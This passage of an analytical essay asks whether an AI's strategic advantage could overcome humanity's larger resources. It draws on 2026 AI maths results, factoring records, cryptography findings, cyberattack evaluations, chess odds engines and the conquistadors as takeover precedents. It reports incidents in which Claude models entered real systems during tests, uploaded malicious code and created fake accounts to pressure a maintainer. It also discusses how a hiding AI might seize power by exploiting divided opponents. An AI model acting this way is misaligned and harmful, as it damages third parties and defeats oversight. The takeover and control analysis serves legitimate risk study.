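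In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) read OpenAI's charts as showing that researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July and that lines of code changed per person had followed the same trend, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and AI ought to be speeding up research at both companies. If that reading is right, the pattern is also what we would expect if chips, rather than people's time, now limit how many experiments OpenAI can run. But researchers with better tools may be choosing their experiments more carefully, so a nearly flat count could hide real progress.

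OpenAI had earlier reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure measures how long the agents run, not what they discover. Like Epoch AI's token-based counts of digital workers, it is a measure of input.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI can come up with research ideas in addition to writing the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), in which people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both taste and execution. On the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems, so debugging may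 still be a weak link. Choosing what to do next may be less of a weak link. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

At Anthropic, the pace of progress has risen far less than the output of code. Cunningham and colleagues quote a roughly eightfold rise in code merged per engineer there between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the best estimate of the change in the company's pace is about twofold. A twofold gain still matters in a race, because a company that advances twice as fast as its rivals for a year gains a lead equal to a year of their progress. If AI causes most of the gain, the lead may help the company go even faster. Extrapolating from METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating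 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI could be fully running its own improvement in less than a year, though he acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

### Work outside AI companies

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the best measure of how much ordinary paid work AI can do. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. That figure is now old and predates Claude Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the previous record for task length.

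Tadepalli's ceiling gives a rough idea of what such shares could mean. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise output by at most 7 per cent if AI could do 2.5 per cent of all tasks in the economy. If AI could do 40 per cent of them, output could rise to at most about 3.7 times its original level. The real ceilings are lower, because the index covers only work that people can do remotely, but the comparison shows how quickly a ceiling can rise when AI learns new tasks, even without more chips.

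So far, little of this has reached the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

Bottlenecks can ease as AI companies spend their growing revenue on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model as a second loop, slower than the first. It depends on power stations, construction and local politics. They note that opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

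## Where thinking alone is enough: mathematics, cryptography and software attack

Some work involves almost no physical waiting. A mathematician needs no factory to finish a proof, and an intruder soon learns whether an attack on a computer has worked. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking should speed up such projects almost in proportion. AI made its most startling gains of 2026 in these fields, and those gains are the best evidence that bottlenecks won't keep its advantage small everywhere. They give much less support to the compute ratio as a measure of that advantage, because most of the results seem to have taken very little compute.

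### The Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a particular function equals zero, and the answer helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude models. Few people had expected one so soon. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters had put the chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year at 10 per cent. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it had found a related result while trying.

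*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had Claude work with him on combining two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude suggested how many times to repeat a key construction, and Alpöge expected that choice to astonish other mathematicians.

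OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture with far less human guidance. The conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). OpenAI released the proof on 6 October along with hundreds of other results from an unreleased model. Most of these came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

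The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found OpenAI's paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, but she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". So the model did more than apply known methods faster than people could.

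AI's successes extended beyond a few problems that happened to suit it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the rate was about 1 per cent a year.

### Quick and reliable checks

Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis that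 experts had already vetted, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he wrote one of these checkers after AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and the other checkers. Some had worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so unprompted.

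Checking used to be much slower. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A mathematician had already been reading the draft for months, but people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Parallel copies are much more useful when their answers can be checked reliably, because only one of thousands of attempts has to succeed. The copies can also divide up the work. In August, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. The agents wrote intermediate statements, checked each other's work and finished in eleven days. People contributed no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

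A proof checker verifies only the statement it is given. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution of another Millennium problem does not match the company's written argument. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the written argument could still be wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should also make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams says the methods may not generalise much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, leaving models that solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Both views can be true, because no program can check a wedding plan in advance. No program can check a plan of conquest in advance either, except for any mathematics or software in it.

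### What the proofs cost

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result in the October release took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. Binder used information like this to estimate how many operations the proofs took, and warns that the estimates are highly uncertain.

| Task | Estimated operations | Estimated cost |
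|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem (mean of nine) | 2.7 × 10^19 | $110 |
| Writing a proof in Lean (mean of 49) | 2.3 × 10^20 | $940 |
| Solving the Navier–Stokes problem | 6.5 × 10^23 | $2.7 million |

Binder assumes a person would have needed at least as long as it takes to write a research paper, which he puts at 0.37 years of full-time work. At 2,000 hours a year and Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, a brain would perform about 2.7 × 10^21 operations in that time. The AI therefore solved a typical problem with about a hundredth of the compute one brain would have used, so anyone relying on the compute ratio would have expected the person to win.

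This comparison leaves out the AI's failures and the compute used to train it. If the AI failed a hundred times for every success, it would use about as much compute per success as the successful person, though people fail at famous problems too. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) similarly complained that an earlier OpenAI release gave the cost of the solutions but not of the failed attempts.

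By Binder's estimates, the Navier–Stokes proof used about 24,000 times as much compute as the average for the other nine. The problem is whether the equations for the smooth flow of a fluid can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that they can. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000, and they took 88 hours.

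Large-scale compute probably helped there, but it wasn't enough on every problem. OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, which then included the Riemann hypothesis, but announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later with a different model and his own ideas. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that Anthropic's computing power must have been essential, but notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much he used. Without that figure, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the difference came from compute.

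Better models seem to have mattered more than extra hardware. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that the company began training its new model on 28 August. By 21 September, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI's stock of chips can't have changed much in those three and a half weeks.

### Factoring: more compute against better ideas

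Factoring provides a cleaner comparison between compute and ideas. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. The length of that number in bits is the key length. The best general method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes roughly this many steps to factor a large number *N*:

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

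The formula omits a correction that changes slowly with key length, so it is better for comparing keys of similar length than for predicting the exact amount of work. It gives the following amounts of work relative to factoring an 829-bit number, the public record from 2020 until this September.

| Key length | Work relative to 829 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 |
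| 1,024 bits | about 200 |
| 2,048 bits | about 230 billion |

Lengthening the key by only 8 per cent, from 829 to 896 bits, multiplies the work by almost seven. The 2020 record took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, so 896 bits would have taken roughly 18,000 with the same equipment and software.

PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how two people broke the factoring record in September. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the help of Devin, the company's coding agent. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits using Claude. In both cases, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs and then used idle machines.

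Neither record needed a new mathematical idea, and the hardware had probably been available for some time. The world's AI compute has grown more than a hundredfold in four years, while the new record needed less than a sevenfold increase in work. The AI agents seem to have done the programming that nobody had got round to. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. That would take about 30 times the work of his own record, according to the formula.

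With a million times the compute that Weis needed, the same method would factor numbers of only about 1,480 bits, well short of the 2,048-bit keys in common use. A better method can make a much larger difference. Before the number field sieve, the best general method was the quadratic sieve, whose number of steps grows roughly as exp(√(ln *N* × ln ln *N*)). A rival still using it would need around 600 times as many computational steps as one using the number field sieve to factor an 896-bit number, and around 800 million times as many for a 2,048-bit number.

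### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

AI itself has begun to find mathematical weaknesses in cryptography. Willison reports that Anthropic announced some in July, after spending $100,000 on tokens for its Claude Mythos Preview model. On 30 November, the company published four papers by an internal model about lattice problems, which underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a much faster quantum algorithm for some of these problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't break the American standards based on lattices, but the panel expected people to improve the attack. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems.

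Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a separate and potentially more serious discovery on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). Both told the United States government before the public. They are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. But both companies now plan to switch to those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027.

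Government agencies took the discovery seriously. Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up the same switch immediately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the finding is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), but it also saw no immediate threat. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that 2,048-bit RSA is safe from these attacks.

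Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot judge how large this advance is. A mathematical weakness could slightly reduce the computation an attack needs, or it could make an impossible attack practical, as comparing the two factoring methods shows. Nobody could have used the number of chips Anthropic and OpenAI own to predict which it would be.

### Attacks on software

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well AI models could attack a simulated corporate network (Folkerts et al., *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, 2026). A complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 14 hours. Letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million increased the number of steps they completed by up to 59 per cent, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit to this improvement.

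So using ten times the inference compute increased progress by a factor of at most about 1.6. Using a newer model increased it much more. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

A partial attack may achieve nothing, so modest gains near the end of the sequence matter a great deal. In April, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

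Models have since broken into real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

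*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July incident at the AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. It found no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

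These cases show that current models can get into some real systems without a person directing each step, but not that they can defeat an organisation that is expecting an attack. The testers had told the models to attack and given them the tools, and the victims had no warning.

Criminals have had more practice against defenders. In November, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, so they did not need a frontier company's hardware.

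Attacks can still do enormous damage without being new. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold, and many of the cases are thought to involve AI. If each attempt costs very little, an attacker can try thousands of organisations and profit from the few that have neglected their defences.

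### From a discovery to power

In all three fields, an AI gets feedback quickly, and anyone can copy a successful result at almost no cost. Neither finding a result nor copying it requires waiting for cells to grow or buildings to go up. The Results premise holds far better here than in drug development.

An attacker still needs access to something valuable. In October, the security company Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the intrusion had not exposed its model weights or source code. Getting into a company's network is far less than controlling the company, and many things a conqueror would want, such as soldiers' obedience, are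 not stored on a computer.

Defenders can also make a discovery useless by fixing the weakness. A software company can copy a repair as easily as an attacker can copy an attack, but its customers have to install the repair, and some old devices may never receive it. Replacing an encryption method takes longer, as the companies' own target of 2027 shows, and it can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and can decrypt once they have the discovery. A mathematical discovery could therefore give an attacker months or years of advantage, but only if defenders didn't know about it or were slow to respond.

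The same models can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do and write safer software. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression program, into the Lean language and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Such a proof rules out whole classes of error, but only those the theorem covers.

A discoverer also can't count on a long lead. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked on fluid equations for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it began its own work after hearing rumours on 1 September that others had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI had its proof four days later. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP≠VNP, a central conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic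 calculations, and OpenAI released its own later that day.

A mathematical proof keeps its value when a rival finds another, but an attacker has to use a software weakness before someone repairs it. Even a few hours, though, could be long enough to break into a great many computers.

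## Skill against resources, and opponents who also have AI

Breaking into many computers gives an AI power over people only if those people can't recover or fight back. An AI may plan better than anyone and still have far fewer soldiers, weapons and chips than everyone who would oppose it. So the Power premise depends on how large a disadvantage in resources an AI can overcome with skill. Chess offers unusually good measurements of this, because strong players have long removed some of their own pieces when playing weaker opponents.

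### Chess with missing pieces

Players call such a handicap "odds", so at queen odds the stronger player starts without a queen. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), titotal tried several handicaps against Stockfish 14. He puts his rating at about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish's at 3,549. Those ratings would give him about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game.

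| Stockfish played without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game |
| A rook | Drew once after about 20 losses, then won once after about 30 more games |
| Two bishops | Won two of four games |
| A queen | Won nine of ten games |

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal avoided risks and traded pieces whenever he could. Chess players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three, and a pawn as one. By that count, he started with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once both sides had traded all their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with. He still won easily when he gave Stockfish more time and a deeper search.

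titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. titotal replied that an amateur can beat a grandmaster with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face the world's combined armed forces while still relying on humans for electricity. He doesn't claim to know how big an advantage would play the part of the queen. It would have to be far more than 30 per cent more people, he thinks, because secrecy, new technology and betrayal all favour the cleverer side in the real world.

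The experiment is small, but its more serious flaw is that Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against best replies, so it gives little preference to moves that set traps most people would fall into. A commenter in the discussion *when do brains beat brawn in chess*, rated about 2,100 for fast games on the website Lichess, won on the first attempt against Stockfish 16 when the engine started without a rook, but lost badly to LeelaQueenOdds, an engine prepared for playing without a queen.

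### Engines built to play from behind

LeelaQueenOdds is a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by AlphaZero's method. In early 2024, its developers began using a setting called contempt, which makes the engine choose moves as if its opponent were weaker than itself. They then trained a network for knight odds. According to Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, the earlier version played the training games against an engine that imitates strong human players.

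| Date | Opponent | Leela played without | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | A knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 2, 2, 6 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | A knight | 15 minutes | 14, 2, 2 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | A knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 6, 7, 1 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | A knight | 60 minutes | 1, 5, 2 |
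| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes | 7, 5, 2 |

All five opponents are grandmasters. Each player also gained between 2 and 30 seconds per move. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports the Navara and Liang results. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so most of the change between their matches probably reflects the new network. All six of Leela's wins against Liang came in the ten fastest games. In the four slower games, Liang won once and drew three times.

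Benjamin, a former United States champion who advised IBM on Deep Blue, had an hour per game and narrowly won. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds engines, reported the result in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The next day he added that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had just lost to the same engine 8.5 to 0.5 in games of about three minutes. Nakamura lost 14 to 2 at knight odds. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes his surprise at then losing at rook odds as well.

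A stricter test took place in November 2025, when strong players competed for prize money at a Jerusalem chess club. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds in which each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. In every game that a human won, the winner played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. The organisers estimate that, with this much time, a player rated about 2,400, a typical international master, would break even at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster, rated about 2,600, would break even at knight odds. Many of the players were teenagers who may have been better than their ratings, so Leela's results may be a little more impressive than they look.

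Slow play helped the humans a lot. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2,321 in the slower Jerusalem games and 2,909 in three-minute games against players from the world's top fifty, a gap of about 600 points. In a 60-move game, the slower format gives a person about two hours instead of five minutes, or 24 times as long. That is roughly 130 points for each doubling of human thinking time. Stockfish 14 gained at most 38 points from a doubling when it played itself, so the slower thinker may benefit far more from extra time than the faster one. A human defender would therefore want to slow a conflict down, but a real attacker, unlike a chess player, can often choose the pace.

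In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's developers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games at queen-for-knight odds, in which Leela plays without its queen and the human without a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster. The developers then allowed an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, won the prize, by 20 points to 14. On average, people needed more than 70 moves to beat the engine. A second challenge, with Leela missing both knights, began on 21 March. Kaufman expected that this prize, too, would probably go to a player of about 2,700 strength.

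Chess programmer Christopher Whittington thought these results proved nothing, because people make silly mistakes in such fast games. In the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), Kaufman conceded that the engine's rating would fall by several hundred points at long time controls. He also wrote that players rated below about 2,300 generally can't win a blitz match even at full queen odds. If slow play lowers that threshold by 600 points, a player would need a rating of around 1,700 to break even, whereas titotal, rated 1,100, won nine games in ten against Stockfish. The estimate is rough, but the developers clearly made engines better at playing without a queen in two years.

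### A better model of the opponent

Most of the Jerusalem games ran on a single Nvidia 5090, a graphics card sold for home computers. The engine played up to 12 games at once and moved at blitz speed, while each opponent could think for much longer. The card's peak is several hundred trillion operations a second, less than Carlsmith's central estimate for one human brain. By that estimate, most of the humans lost despite having more compute and an extra rook.

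More compute can make a chess engine worse at playing with a handicap. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured how often Leela, starting without its queen, beat a fixed opponent with its ordinary search and with one that allows for the opponent's mistakes.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the ordinary search | Wins allowing for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
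| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

As an ordinary search goes deeper, it concentrates increasingly on the opponent's best replies, so it stops setting traps, which fail against perfect play. Joshi's method also begins by estimating which replies are good, but it stops updating the probability of each reply after a fixed number of positions. The engine then keeps searching deeper for its own best moves while still assuming that the opponent will make a shallower thinker's mistakes. Joshi reports that this added 150 rating points in online games against people.

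Once the search allowed for mistakes, extra compute helped again. Searching 200 times as many positions improved the odds of winning about eightfold, so the odds grew roughly as the number of positions to the power of 0.4. But changing the method while keeping the search at 20,000 positions raised the win rate from 25 to 82 per cent.

Skill also gives less of an advantage to a player with few resources. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* examines results for a bot that offers larger handicaps. The results probably overstate the bot's strength, because people who start winning often stop or choose a harder setting, and people who play quickly because Leela does make more mistakes. A commenter on the post who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life eventually beat the bot when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces, Leela had few possible moves, so its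 superhuman search was worth much less and the commenter could check each move for danger.

### What chess leaves out

A real conflict differs from chess in ways that mostly favour a clever attacker. In chess, both players can see everything, the rules never change, nobody can recruit the other side's pieces, and the human knows that the game has started. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was weak, so people might not discover the conflict until it was over.

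Humans defending against an AI takeover can practise more freely than the AI can. The Leela odds bots had played a million games by December 2025, and could lose without consequence. An AI planning to seize power could rehearse parts of its plan, but it couldn't learn from repeated failed attempts at a real coup. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a similar point from researchers on AI control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. People testing the safeguards can fail and try again, while an AI that gets caught will probably be in a much worse position.

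The human players also had no tools. The Jerusalem organisers met in person and paid prizes partly to rule out cheating with an engine. A player with an extra rook and Stockfish on a phone would have beaten Leela nearly every time. A contributor to Whittington's thread pointed out that the odds engines are designed to induce blunders and can't win without them.

Extra material in chess is also worth more to a better player. According to Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a good club player and only about 50 to a typical eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. If wars work the same way, good AI advice would add to the defenders' skill and also help them make better use of the numbers and weapons they already have.

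### Why counting soldiers predicts so little

Wars between people are in some ways a better comparison, since they involve secrets, alliances and new weapons. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that measures of resources, such as military budgets and numbers of soldiers, have predicted the winners of battles no better than a coin toss. The political scientist Michael Beckley examined 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that the best single predictor was income per person. Richer countries can usually train their soldiers better and keep complicated equipment working.

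Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that the usual measures of a country's power add up its wealth and forces without subtracting what it spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. As a rough correction, he multiplies total income by income per person. Suppose one country has 100 million people with $50,000 each and another has a billion people with $5,000 each. Both have a total income of $5 trillion, but on Beckley's measure the first is ten times as powerful. He found that measures like this predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than the usual measures did.

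Beckley's finding is a warning about bad measures of resources. Resources still matter, since his better predictor is also based on wealth. A compute ratio is a gross measure too, because it counts chips that are already busy serving customers or running other software.

Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power: Explaining Victory and Defeat in Modern Battle* (2004) explains how the side with more soldiers can lose. Biddle argues that modern weapons are so lethal that troops survive only by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups and coordinating infantry with artillery and other arms. Without these methods, he argues, a large army takes such heavy losses that its numbers hardly matter. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes how Biddle sorted earlier theories into those based on numbers, technology and force employment, which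 is how an army uses what it has. A review of Biddle's book, *Military Power* (2005), concludes that force employment matters about as much in his theory as numbers or technology.

Biddle's theory gives some support to people who expect a brilliant AI to beat opponents with more resources, since armies with similar weapons can perform very differently. But he found that when both sides use the modern methods, results have changed little over time, even though weapons have become far deadlier. A side gains an enormous advantage when it has mastered these methods and its opponent hasn't. Defenders who receive competent AI advice might close much of that gap.

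Battles are also much shorter than wars. The Weekly Sift's *Phillips O’Brien’s “War and Power”* (2026) summarises the historian's complaint that analysts count each side's initial forces and put them into war games that soon produce a winner. The countries that entered the First World War all planned for a quick victory, but the war lasted four years. O'Brien also doubted that Russia's larger forces would bring it an easy victory over Ukraine. In a long war, each side's ability to replace its losses becomes more important, which would favour whoever holds the factories and power stations. An AI that started with few resources would do better to aim for something more like a coup than a long war.

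### Cortés and Pizarro

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the fullest version of the argument from the Spanish conquistadors, which Yudkowsky and Soares also use. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Kokotajlo stresses that these small forces knew little about the places they invaded, quarrelled among themselves, and had better technology and strategy, but not hugely better. He concludes that a small AI faction could conquer much of the world in mildly favourable circumstances.

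Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), reply that the Spaniards never fought alone. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a state that had long been hostile to the Aztecs, and returned with tens of thousands of local allies. By then, smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war, which had followed an epidemic.

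A simple model of battle shows why allies were so important. The engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed that each side loses fighters in proportion to the number of enemies still shooting and the effectiveness of each one. Two forces are then evenly matched when

*q*₁ × *N*₁² = *q*₂ × *N*₂²

where *N* is the number of fighters on a side and *q* is the effectiveness of each. Because the numbers are squared, a force outnumbered ten to one needs fighters who are each a hundred times as effective. Real battles don't follow this law closely, partly because a large army can seldom bring everyone to bear at once. But it does explain why an outnumbered force would try to fight its enemies separately or persuade some of them to change sides.

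Kokotajlo's defenders can fairly answer that finding and managing allies was one of the conquistadors' skills, and that smallpox killed the allies too. Afonso de Albuquerque, the third commander in Kokotajlo's title, captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from disease, though he took ports rather than whole empires. So the precedents are still relevant, but the historians' reply suggests that an AI's chances would depend heavily on how divided its opponents were, and on whether it could offer some of them a better deal than they could get from each other.

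These conquests are evidence against using the compute ratio to predict strategic advantage. The Spaniards had the same kind of brains as the people they conquered, and there were far fewer Spaniards. If the Aztec empire had about five million people, a common estimate, its total brainpower was about 10,000 times that of Cortés's 500 men.

### Humans with AI against AI

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior processing helps much with very long-range plans. They also think that in a conflict with AI, humans would have AI on their side. They distinguish short-term AI, which does jobs that people can evaluate one at a time, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from long-term AI, which pursues its own plans over years. They expect people to have very capable short-term AI by the time anyone builds a dangerous long-term AI. To take over, the long-term AI would therefore have to be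 more powerful than humans with these assistants, which is much harder than being more powerful than humans today.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. Both have superhuman engineers, so the all-AI firm can gain an advantage only from better long-range leadership, and they expect that advantage to be small. They also suggest that developers could extract useful short-term tools from a long-term system, and that people could use short-term AI to check other AIs and to write software with proofs that certain attacks are impossible. Checking a solution is generally easier than finding it, so a weaker assistant could still catch a cleverer attacker's mistakes.

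Chess gives this idea mixed support. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. An assisted defender would still be strong, but nearly all of that strength would come from the AI. If a person had to approve every move, the defence might also be too slow, and the rook-odds results show how much worse people play when they have to hurry. Defenders could let their AI act without approval, but then their safety would depend on how far they could trust it.

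### Who owns the chips

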